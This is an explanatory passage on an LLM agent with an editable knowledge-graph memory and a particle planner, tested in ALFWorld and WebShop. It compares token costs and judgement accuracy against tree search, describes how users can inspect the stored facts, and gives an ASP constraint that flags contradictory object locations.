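The gains were also large with a smaller version of GPT-5 and with Llama 3.3. They don't seem to depend on the particular planner. When Xu and Fekri replaced it with a tree search that used the same graph, the success rate rose slightly, from 92% to 96% in ALFWorld and from 64% to 67% in WebShop with GPT-5. But the tree search used about three times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. In ALFWorld it used about 366,000 per task, compared with 112,000 for the particle planner, so the particles mainly save computation.

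The graph seems to help the language model judge actions. With GPT-5 in ALFWorld, about 86% of the actions it approved were right when it saw statements from the graph, compared with about 78% when it saw the full history. These percentages are calculated from a published score that subtracts wrong approvals from right ones. The form of the question mattered even more when the planner judged progress. Asking the language model for a yes or no led to 29 errors in ALFWorld, while asking it to estimate the fraction of the task completed led to 89.

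A person can inspect this memory in a way that isn't possible with a neural network's internal state. If the agent keeps looking for a mug in the wrong room, the user can find the outdated statement "mug 1, at, table 2" and delete it. Chiatti and colleagues place graphs roughly midway between neural representations and formal logic, because people can change them and they also work with neural systems. However, the language model still decides which statements to retrieve, which action to propose and what counts as progress, so a user can't tell from correct statements why it chose a bad action. Xu and Fekri measured task success, token use and the accuracy of the language model's judgements, but not whether people understood or corrected the agent more easily.

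The graph also doesn't enforce any logic. If the language model adds "mug 1, at, sink 1" but forgets to remove the old location, the mug is in two places at once and both statements look equally valid. An ASP constraint could catch the contradiction:

```
:- at(X,P), at(X,Q), P != Q.
```

It forbids any answer set in which an object is in two places. The solver can't determine which location is out of date, but the agent could go and look before acting on either one.
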